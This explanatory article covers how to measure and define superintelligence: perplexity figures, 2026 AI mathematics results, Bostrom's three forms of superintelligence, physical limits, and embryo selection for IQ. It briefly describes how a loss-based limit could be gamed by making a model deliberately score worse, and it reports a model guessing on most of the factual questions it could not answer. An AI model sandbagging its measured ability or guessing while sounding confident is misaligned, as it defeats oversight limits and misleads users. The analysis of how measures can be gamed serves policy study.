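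A good predictor is also a good compressor. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so likely tokens get short codes. The three tokens above take 6.6 bits with the weaker model and 3.6 with the stronger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats this as central to modern AI and argues that most other techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text.

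Prediction may track ability because text records the results of thinking. Being able to calculate helps a model predict the next line of a calculation, and understanding a program helps it predict the program's output. Predicting text is sometimes harder than writing it. A person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by its factors, but a model has to factor the product to predict what comes next. Prediction scores are therefore not limited by the ability of the people who wrote the text, which makes them an attractive measure for systems above human level.

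However, the loss L does not show where that range ends. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which was not superintelligent. Much of L comes from ordinary wording and style, so a rare, difficult reasoning step hardly affects the average. In experiments with small models, researchers have used loss to predict average error across a group of tasks, but performance on a single task is harder to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

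### OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November 2026 to persuade other developers to adopt the measure, partly as a basis for shared limits. The figures cover base models, which have finished pretraining (the stage in which they learn to predict text) but not the later training that turns them into assistants. OpenAI tested these models on parts of its codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

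Mowshowitz reads the figures as showing little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also scored about the same as each other. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and log-perplexity fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model scored better still.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the log-perplexity of the 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out the internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling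 laws would suggest a slowdown, since each tenfold increase in computing power normally reduces loss by less than the one before.

The acceleration is striking, but it comes from a few models and one dataset, which OpenAI admits is small. Cotra and colleagues discuss what further data would help to interpret it. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, to help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, because developers have recently trained their models more heavily on code, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence from 19 models that anyone can download. Their perplexities on code, web text and miscellaneous writing correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference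 to his main result. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it, because the models were not OpenAI's.

Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 25. If the old tokenizer cuts it into 25 tokens, L is 1.0. If a new one cuts it into 20 longer tokens, L rises to 1.25, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids this problem, and companies would have to agree on a correction like this before comparing their figures.

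Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. That curve also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He had reservations about basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes models capable. The base model's loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining that rewards successful answers and teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code.

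GPT-5.2 could do much more than GPT-4, yet by OpenAI's figures their base models were about equally good at predicting text. Ivanov estimated how much progress this measure misses by fitting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to their release dates and their base models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error. At a fixed log-perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%) therefore happened without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

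Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A company facing a limit would want its model to look worse, the reverse of the usual reason for gaming a benchmark. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to something that does occur in text, its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. In a milder version, a company could make its model put half of its probability on a meaningless symbol, then ignore that symbol in use. This would halve the probability of every correct token and raise L by ln 2, or 0.69, which would cancel more than four years of progress at the 2026 rate. An inspector would catch something so crude, but subtler versions may be harder to spot. Kaplan also worried that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which the measure does not capture.

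### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Both measures reduce a model to one number. Many critics think intelligence is a collection of skills rather than a single quantity, and that an average hides the differences between those skills. *AI Measurement Science* argues that a model's average accuracy reveals little about why it succeeds, where it fails or how its abilities carry over to other tasks.

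Defenders of measuring ability with a single number point to correlations between test scores. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. A single factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people's scores. AI models' benchmark scores are also correlated, so one number per model fits Epoch AI's data reasonably well.

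The correlations between AI models' scores on different tests are weaker evidence that the underlying skills are related than they appear. In a school with pupils from 5 to 18, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models have had more computing power, better data and more training of every kind, so their scores would rise together even if the skills were unrelated. Epoch AI has also found a second dimension in the scores, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models share a particular pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

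A system far better than every person at every mental skill would be superintelligent however anyone weighted the skills. The weights matter when a system is ahead on some skills and behind on others, as today's models are.

### The models of December 2026

AI systems are furthest ahead of humans in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. The model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of the problems it was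 given, but human mathematicians had not solved those either, so these failures do not show that it is worse than they are.

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approach the best answer to a problem, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a fast method for this problem that guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

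Other mathematicians recognised their own ideas in places where they had not thought to use them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick from his own papers that appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

Anthropic's internal models have since produced comparable results. On 20 November its employee Levent Alpöge, working with them, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December the company posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence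 solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that the answer is no, and that a counterexample has passed computer proof checkers.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematical papers were solved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. djbinder calls the systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and these figures support that description. They do not measure the separate skills of posing good problems and explaining the answers.

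Results elsewhere are much less even. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable first of 74 models, but the firm's other tests show clear weaknesses among the leaders. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Not all current models share this fault, as Google's Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on only 4% a month earlier. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave models ten tasks with a simulated body, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Mowshowitz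 (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Ethan Mollick, who calls Fable "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

Measured against the definitions in the previous section, today's models come out as follows:

| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman in a narrow domain | Met | Chess engines met it long ago, and AI now meets it at solving open mathematical problems |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Not met | It must surpass everyone in all intellectual activities |
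| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not met | It allows few exceptions, and models still fall short at ordinary office work |
| Levels of AGI, top level | Not met | The same failures count, though robot control does not, because the framework leaves out physical tasks |
| Bostrom (2014) | Not met on a natural reading | "Nearly every domain" allows some gaps, but routine professional work is a large one |
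| Sanders–Casar bill, performance test | Depends on the humans | Models plausibly exceed an average adult in most domains, but not the best specialist in each |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not met, though nobody can run the full test | It covers virtually all human activities |
| Legg–Hutter measure | Cannot be tested | Nobody can calculate the score, and it sets no threshold |

When a definition covers nearly everything, it is much easier to show that a system fails it than that it passes. Nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts for a ten-year test, but a model that cannot reliably do the work of one employee has already failed. In mathematics alone, the models have passed the nearest practical substitute for the Genewein test, since whole research communities had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for far longer than ten years. Genewein and colleagues' alternative test, whether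 people still add anything, is harder to apply even there, because Alpöge worked with the models and the finished proof does not show how far they would have got without him.

These verdicts combine results from different systems. Internal models produced Anthropic's two famous proofs, whereas Hong's test used released models. The released models are also strong at this kind of work: Anthropic credits Fable and Mythos 5.2 with solving two open problems in black-hole physics and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But an internal model might also do better at office work, and outsiders will not know until its developer releases it or lets them test it.

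## Exceeding a human mind by speed, by numbers and by quality

OpenAI's mathematical results don't show whether its model reasons better than a mathematician or only works faster and on more problems at once. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. One system could have all three advantages, but each works differently and faces different obstacles.

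### Speed

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times. Typical values of 200 and 2 billion give a ratio of ten million. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide, gives the same figure in its summary of Bostrom's chapter. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while a signal sent as light travels 2.5 million times as fast.

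These ratios compare individual components, but the brain has about 86 billion neurons working at the same time, and a computer may need a great many steps to reproduce what they do together. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites an estimate that software copying a whole brain would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second to match its speed. If the lower figure is right, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would run such a mind at human speed, however fast its clock. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) finds it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. He thinks a superintelligence might owe more to a very large memory and an efficient way to search it.

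A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person's would get through a year of thought in just under nine hours, and a forty-year career in about two weeks. If it asked a colleague a question and the answer took ten seconds, the wait would feel like nearly three hours. People trying to supervise it would struggle to keep up. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope with the slowness of the outside world by being very small or living in a virtual one.

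Waiting also limits what the mind can achieve. Take a ten-year research project that consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A thousandfold faster thinker finishes the nine years in 3.3 days but still waits a year for the results, so the project takes a year and three days. That is 9.9 times faster, not a thousand. Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with many processors, gives the general rule:

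speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the original time that can be accelerated, and n is how many times faster that part becomes. However large n is, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

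The calculation assumes that the waiting time stays the same, which is probably too pessimistic. A fast thinker has more time to choose informative experiments, and it can run several at once or replace some with simulations. If it cut the waiting in the ten-year project from a year to a month, it would finish about 108 times sooner. But Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace observation. Speed should therefore help most in mathematics and programming, and much less in testing whether a drug prevents dementia, because researchers must still wait for the patients to age.

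### Numbers

A new human researcher takes two or three decades to raise and educate. The owner of a digital mind can copy it as soon as there is hardware to run the copy, which already knows everything the original had learned. Genewein and colleagues add that identical instances can also share the learning process. Each instance works on different tasks, and the developer averages the resulting adjustments and applies the average to every instance, so that each benefits from the others' experience.

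Copies might also cooperate better than people. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson showed why large groups of self-interested people struggle to act together even when they all want the same thing. Each member's contribution makes little difference, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Sotala argues that developers could build minds without self-interest, especially where many copies exist and losing one hardly matters. However, copies may share the same blind spots. If ten independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a mistake, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If the ten are copies that reason in the same way, it could be as high as 50%. Genewein and colleagues list diversity as one of the main sources of human collective intelligence and leave open whether a group of near-identical language models can match it.

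More minds help most when a task splits into independent parts, such as translating a thousand documents. *Superintelligence 5* contrasts this with looking for one fact on the internet. Somebody working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. It concludes that a single mind that is fast enough can do anything a comparable group can, because it can do the parts in turn without explaining them to anybody. Amdahl's law also applies to groups, with n as the number of workers. In practice, though, extra workers often let an organisation attempt a larger problem rather than finish the old one sooner.

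Communication can cancel the gain from adding members to a group, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the group does. Ten members form 45 pairs, twenty form 190, and a thousand form 499,500. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that doubling a group of AI agents from 10 to 20 raised the average number of completed tasks from 102.8 to 187, or 82%, when the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. The agents sent more messages per task, and the group's "pipeline efficiency" fell from 95% to 47%. With GPT-5-mini, it fell from 95% to 30%. Newer models may coordinate better, but the number of possible pairs to manage will still rise as the group grows.

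Organisation can reduce the amount of communication that agents need. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that the number of calls to a language model depends heavily on how the agents work together. One agent taking ten steps makes about ten calls, while five agents that debate each step for three rounds make about 150. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes giving agents specialised roles and limiting whom they can contact, with a coordinator to combine their work. A coordinator needs only a thousand links to reach a thousand agents. Companies do something similar, but a human manager can listen to only a few people, so they add layers of management. Genewein and colleagues think an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee.

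In science, it is hard to tell why extra minds add less than expected. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter used four lists of major advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists can't absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. A graphene researcher replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, needed a flake of the material and a few wires, but a publishable result some years later required an almost perfectly clean stack of several layers. The informal counts fit both explanations. Digital minds with better communication could avoid the organisational problem, but harder experiments would still take them more work.

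### Evidence from human groups

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested whether groups have an equivalent of *g*, the factor that links one person's scores on different mental tests, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave them tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in groups' scores in one study and 44% in another. A group's *c* also had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it later played draughts against a computer.

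A group's *c* was only weakly correlated with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the score of its most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, which Woolley and colleagues attributed largely to women's better average results on the emotion test.

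Researchers connected with the original team have found the factor repeatedly. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, it explained 41% of the variation among online groups that communicated only by text. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found that how members worked together predicted *c* better than their individual skill did. In *High-performing teams* (2024), Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that this analysis covered only the original team's own studies and left out other published work, most of which has conflicting results.

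Independent results are less favourable. Barlow and Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text, while Bates and Gupta concluded that members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In Rowe and colleagues' experiment, two factors fitted the data better than one, though 29 groups are too few to be conclusive. An earlier review by Rowe and others, *g versus c*, put the average correlation between *c* and performance on a separate task at 0.26. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so by this estimate *c* explains about 7% of the variation in performance, compared with 27% in the original draughts test.

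The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) tested 105 pairs on problems with one correct answer and found that the members' intelligence strongly predicted the pair's score. About a third of the pairs did better together than their moderate individual scores would suggest. These pairs took turns less equally than the weakest pairs did, perhaps because the more knowledgeable person took the lead.

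These studies compare small groups of people with one another, so they don't measure how far a group can outperform its best member, let alone how ten thousand copies of a program would compare with one. They do give some reason to doubt that bringing clever minds together is enough to make a capable group. The skills that help human groups may not matter for software, since programs don't have to read each other's faces.

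### Quality

In 1993 Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of living as a dog. If it would not, some differences between minds have nothing to do with speed, and adding more dogs would not help either.

Bostrom's argument for quality superintelligence starts by comparing humans with other animals. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains, since its muscles and teeth are nothing special. A chimpanzee's neurons are about as fast as a person's, yet no number of chimpanzees could design a bridge. Evolution need not have produced the highest possible intelligence in humans, so another mind might be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees.

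He also points out that some people of ordinary intelligence cannot recognise faces or follow a tune, which suggests that these abilities depend on specialised circuits as well as general brainpower. He argues that there may be other useful talents for which no human has the circuits, and that nobody would notice the lack. Sotala describes one suggested by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" for understanding software. Just as people see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light, a mind with this extra sense might see directly that two very different pieces of code do the same job.

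Both arguments make it plausible that better kinds of thinking exist, but neither indicates how much better. The physicist David Deutsch rejects the extrapolation from animals. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", by analogy with computers. A pocket calculator can do only a few jobs, but a machine that can run any program can calculate anything that any other ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch believes that humans crossed a similar threshold and can, in principle, understand anything that has an explanation. He places apes below this threshold and thinks there is no higher one. On this view, a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers.

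The usual reply is that people can't do in practice everything they can do in principle. A person could in principle match Stockfish at chess by working through its program with pencil and paper. But a single processor core can perform about three billion operations in a second, and a person doing one a second without sleep would need 95 years to do as many. Bostrom's definition concerns what people can do in practice, and differences of this size in speed and memory would be enough to meet it. Universal explainers also differ in how good they are at finding explanations. A mathematician who tries the right idea first may finish in a week what takes an equally quick colleague a lifetime. A defender of Deutsch could answer that the colleague can learn the better ideas afterwards.

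AI has recently found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, but mathematicians can follow them, so these results give some support to both sides. A theory that made successful predictions but that no human could learn, even with years of good teaching, would be much stronger evidence against Deutsch, though no AI system is known to have produced one.

Genewein and colleagues discuss an almost opposite doubt, which they call the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already worked out, so they might surpass people in speed and memory without being able to form fundamental concepts of their own. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could derive general relativity, because it would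 lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Nobody has run this experiment at full scale. The new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that models can do more than repeat known methods, but inventing a construction within an existing field is a smaller step than inventing the concept of force. Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of models limited by it could still become superintelligent.

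Bostrom expects the distinction between the three forms to matter less in the long run, because a system with any one of them could eventually develop the others.

### Which advantages a brain could share

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with more computing power, and Sotala's older list adds several that depend on being able to modify the mind. The table combines the two lists and compares each advantage with what a biological brain could do.

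| Advantage | Listed by | Open to a biological brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input, output and communication | Both | Partly, since people can learn to read faster, but speech and hands are slow |
| Faster thinking | Both | Only slightly, because neurons set the pace |
| Larger working memory and storage | Both | Partly, through notes and computers outside the brain |
| Moving to better hardware | Both | No |
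| Exact copying, including memories | Both | No, as a clone would share only the genes |
| Direct transfer of experience or skills | Both | No, people have to teach and practise |
| Better algorithms and new mental modules | Sotala | Partly, through learning, but people cannot redesign their circuits |
| Adjustable motivation, without boredom or fatigue | Sotala | Partly, through rest, habits and drugs |
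| Cooperation without conflicting interests | Sotala | Partly, through institutions and shared aims |
| Freedom from human biases | Sotala | Partly, through training and checks by other people |

A digital mind has some advantages that a brain cannot share at all, because its software is separate from its hardware. Even a digital mind no cleverer than an average person would have them. Current AI already shows them, since it can take in several books within seconds and its owner can run as many copies as they can afford.

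The advantages that depend on modification are less certain. Sotala imagined an AI that engineers had built to be easy to understand and that might read its own design documents. Today's developers have access to every number inside their models but usually cannot tell which ones produce a given ability. They can improve a model by training it further, but this is very different from designing a new mental module. Changing a mind's motivation also risks what Sotala calls wireheading, in which the mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not.

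Brains also have some advantages over machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation may in principle be more energy-efficient than digital computation. They also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general concepts partly because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can send and receive vast amounts of data may have less need to form such concepts.

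### Limits on any intelligence

The physical limit on computation is very distant. Sotala cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which is 10¹⁵ times the highest estimate of the speed needed to copy a human brain. The speed of light is a more practical constraint, especially for a fast mind spread over a large area. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth along the surface. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a person's, that would feel like more than a minute, so its distant parts would have to work fairly independently.

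Other problems become harder so quickly that extra computing power hardly helps. If the work doubles with each item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Computer scientists have proved that, in a version of chess played on larger and larger boards, the time any player needs to play perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. But these limits apply to guaranteeing a perfect answer in the worst case. Good approximations are often enough, and the chess program Stockfish beats everyone without playing perfectly. Some suspected limits may also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the work must grow for a basic class of logic problems.

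Even an ideal reasoner can fail when data are scarce. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and a company tests it on 1,000 people. There is a 90% chance that the drug will kill no one in the trial, and no analysis of those results alone could then distinguish it from a safe drug. A superintelligence might suspect a problem from the drug's chemistry, but it would need other data to know which chemical features are dangerous.

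In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once they reach 6.4°C. An initial error of 0.1°C reaches that point after six doublings, or 12 days. Halving the initial error extends the forecast by only two days. A 60-day forecast would require an initial error of about six billionths of a degree. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

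A superintelligence might predict rain in a certain town 60 days ahead only slightly better than an ordinary person. The person looks up past records, finds that it rains on 30% of days at that time of year, and answers 30%. The superintelligence studies the oceans and every available measurement, and correctly works out that the chance this year is 33%. Forecasters often score such answers by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. The person's expected score is 0.2220 and the superintelligence's is 0.2211, an improvement of 0.4%. To do much better, the superintelligence would need measurements far more precise than any network of weather instruments could supply.

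## Raising human intelligence by biological means

Biological enhancement has to work mainly by improving how well people think, because nobody can copy a living brain or make its neurons fire much faster. Treatments for adults have small effects. Choosing among embryos by their DNA might raise a child's expected IQ by a few points. More ambitious genetic methods could in theory raise it far more, but nobody has made them work in humans.

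### Drugs, brain stimulation and education

In 2020 Roberts and colleagues combined the results of 47 experiments on healthy adults who had taken a "smart drug". Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. D-amphetamine made no significant difference. Gains of that size would equal about 2 and 3 IQ points, but the experiments mostly tested memory, attention and self-control, and only while the drug was active. The drugs may not help with harder thinking at all. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers such drugs and some difficult packing puzzles, and found that the volunteers put in more effort but chose their moves less well.

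Results for brain stimulation vary with the method. In a 2016 meta-analysis by Dedoncker and colleagues, healthy people who had weak direct current applied to the front of the head responded about 0.1 standard deviations faster but no more accurately. In 2023, Grover and colleagues found modest to moderate gains in several abilities across 102 studies of alternating current. Those studies averaged fewer than 30 participants, and some tested patients or older people, who may have more to regain.

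Education is the best-supported way to raise IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points, depending on the method of comparison. But most of the evidence concerns children and teenagers who stayed at school a little longer, so it gives no reason to expect that decades of extra schooling would keep adding points at that rate.

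Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, dismisses most treatments of this kind as "weaksauce". He offers no data, but argues that magnetic stimulation might help people reach their best thinking more often but would not improve it, since they already reach it sometimes.

He also cites "Algernon's law", the idea that if evolution could easily have made a change to the brain and did not, the change probably has a drawback. The law is named after the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story whose enhanced intelligence did not last. A drug that adjusts the level of an existing brain chemical makes the sort of change evolution could have made. The law has exceptions. A brain that burns more energy is no longer a serious problem for people with plenty of food, and breeders can select much more strongly than nature does. The genetic methods rely on this second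 exception.

Small gains still matter to the people who get them, and Benson-Tilsen thinks removing lead from the environment should be a priority. LessWrong's *FAQ* on weak amplification argues that the hard part is finding a good reason to believe a method raises general intelligence at all. Anyone with such a reason could probably develop the method into a strong one.

### How embryo selection works

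In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and grows the embryos for about five days. An embryologist takes a few cells from the outer layer of each, and a laboratory reads their DNA. A company then adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait. The clinic transfers the highest-scoring embryo to the womb.

Here is the calculation for two embryos and three imaginary variants:

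| Variant | Effect per copy (IQ points) | Copies in embryo A | Copies in embryo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.08 | 0 | 2 |
| **Score** | | **+0.15** | **+0.26** |

Embryo B scores 0.11 points higher. A real score may include millions of variants, and researchers estimate their weights by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of adults.

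This method can wrongly attribute the effects of a family's advantages to its genes. If a variant happens to be common among wealthy families who can afford good schools, the schools' effect will be counted as the variant's. Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that a score that mainly identifies privileged families is useless for choosing between embryos, because they have the same parents. The proper test is whether the sibling with the higher score also tends to have the higher IQ.

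### The expected gain

The average gain over picking one of the couple's embryos at random is

expected gain = M(n) × r × σ

- M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is how far above average the best of n embryos should be.
- r is the score's accuracy, its correlation among siblings with the genetic part of their IQ.
- σ is the genetic spread among siblings, the standard deviation of that genetic part.

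A common value for σ is 7.5 points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If genes account for half of this, the genetic variance is 112.5. About half of the genetic variance, 56.25, is found among children of the same parents, and the square root of that is 7.5.

| Embryos | M(n) | Gain at perfect accuracy | Gain at accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
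| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

Doubling the accuracy doubles the gain, whereas using ten times as many embryos helps much less. The formula also assumes that the best embryo becomes a baby, but it often doesn't. The second-best of ten is only 1.00 standard deviations above average, so if the clinic has to use that one, the gain at accuracy 0.4 falls from 4.6 points to 3.0.

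The figures for perfect accuracy come from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) put the gain at about 2.5 points. The estimates differ mainly because Shulman and Bostrom calculated what selection could achieve once scientists understood all the relevant genetics, while Karavani and colleagues used the scores available in 2019, which explained only a few per cent of the differences in IQ. Karavani and colleagues also emphasised how uncertain the result is for any one child. They checked the method on height in large real families, and in most of them the child with the top score was not the tallest.

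### How accurate the scores are now

Companies usually report accuracy in another form, R², the share of the differences in IQ across the population that the score explains. Half of the score's variance lies among siblings, so r × σ in the formula becomes 15 × √(R²/2). This puts the main estimates for ten embryos on one scale:

| Estimate | Share of IQ differences explained | Gain from 10 embryos |
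|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect prediction | All the genetic part | 11.5 |
| Branwen, upper bound | 33% | 9 |
| Gusev, upper bound | 14% | 6 |
| Herasight, as measured | 12.6% | 5.8 |
| Herasight, corrected for test error | 20% | 7.3 |
| Nucleus Genomics | 19% | 7.2 |

In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen used the share of IQ variation that common genetic variants seemed to explain in 2016 to set an upper bound on the gain from selecting embryos. He estimated that selection using the genetic scores available then would gain about 3 IQ points. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev calculated a stricter upper bound of 6 points from a later study that compared siblings, which removes the effect of family advantages. He notes that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average between two tests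 taken a month apart.

The US company Herasight tested its genetic score for intelligence on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large medical database. In its preprint *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, the score had a correlation of 0.41 with test results among unrelated people. The equivalent figure among siblings was 0.36, so family advantages explained little of the score's ability to predict results. The test had only 13 questions, and people's results on two occasions correlated at 0.61. Random error of this kind makes the measured correlation lower than the real one. Correcting for it, and including a smaller sample of American children, raised the figure for siblings to about 0.45.

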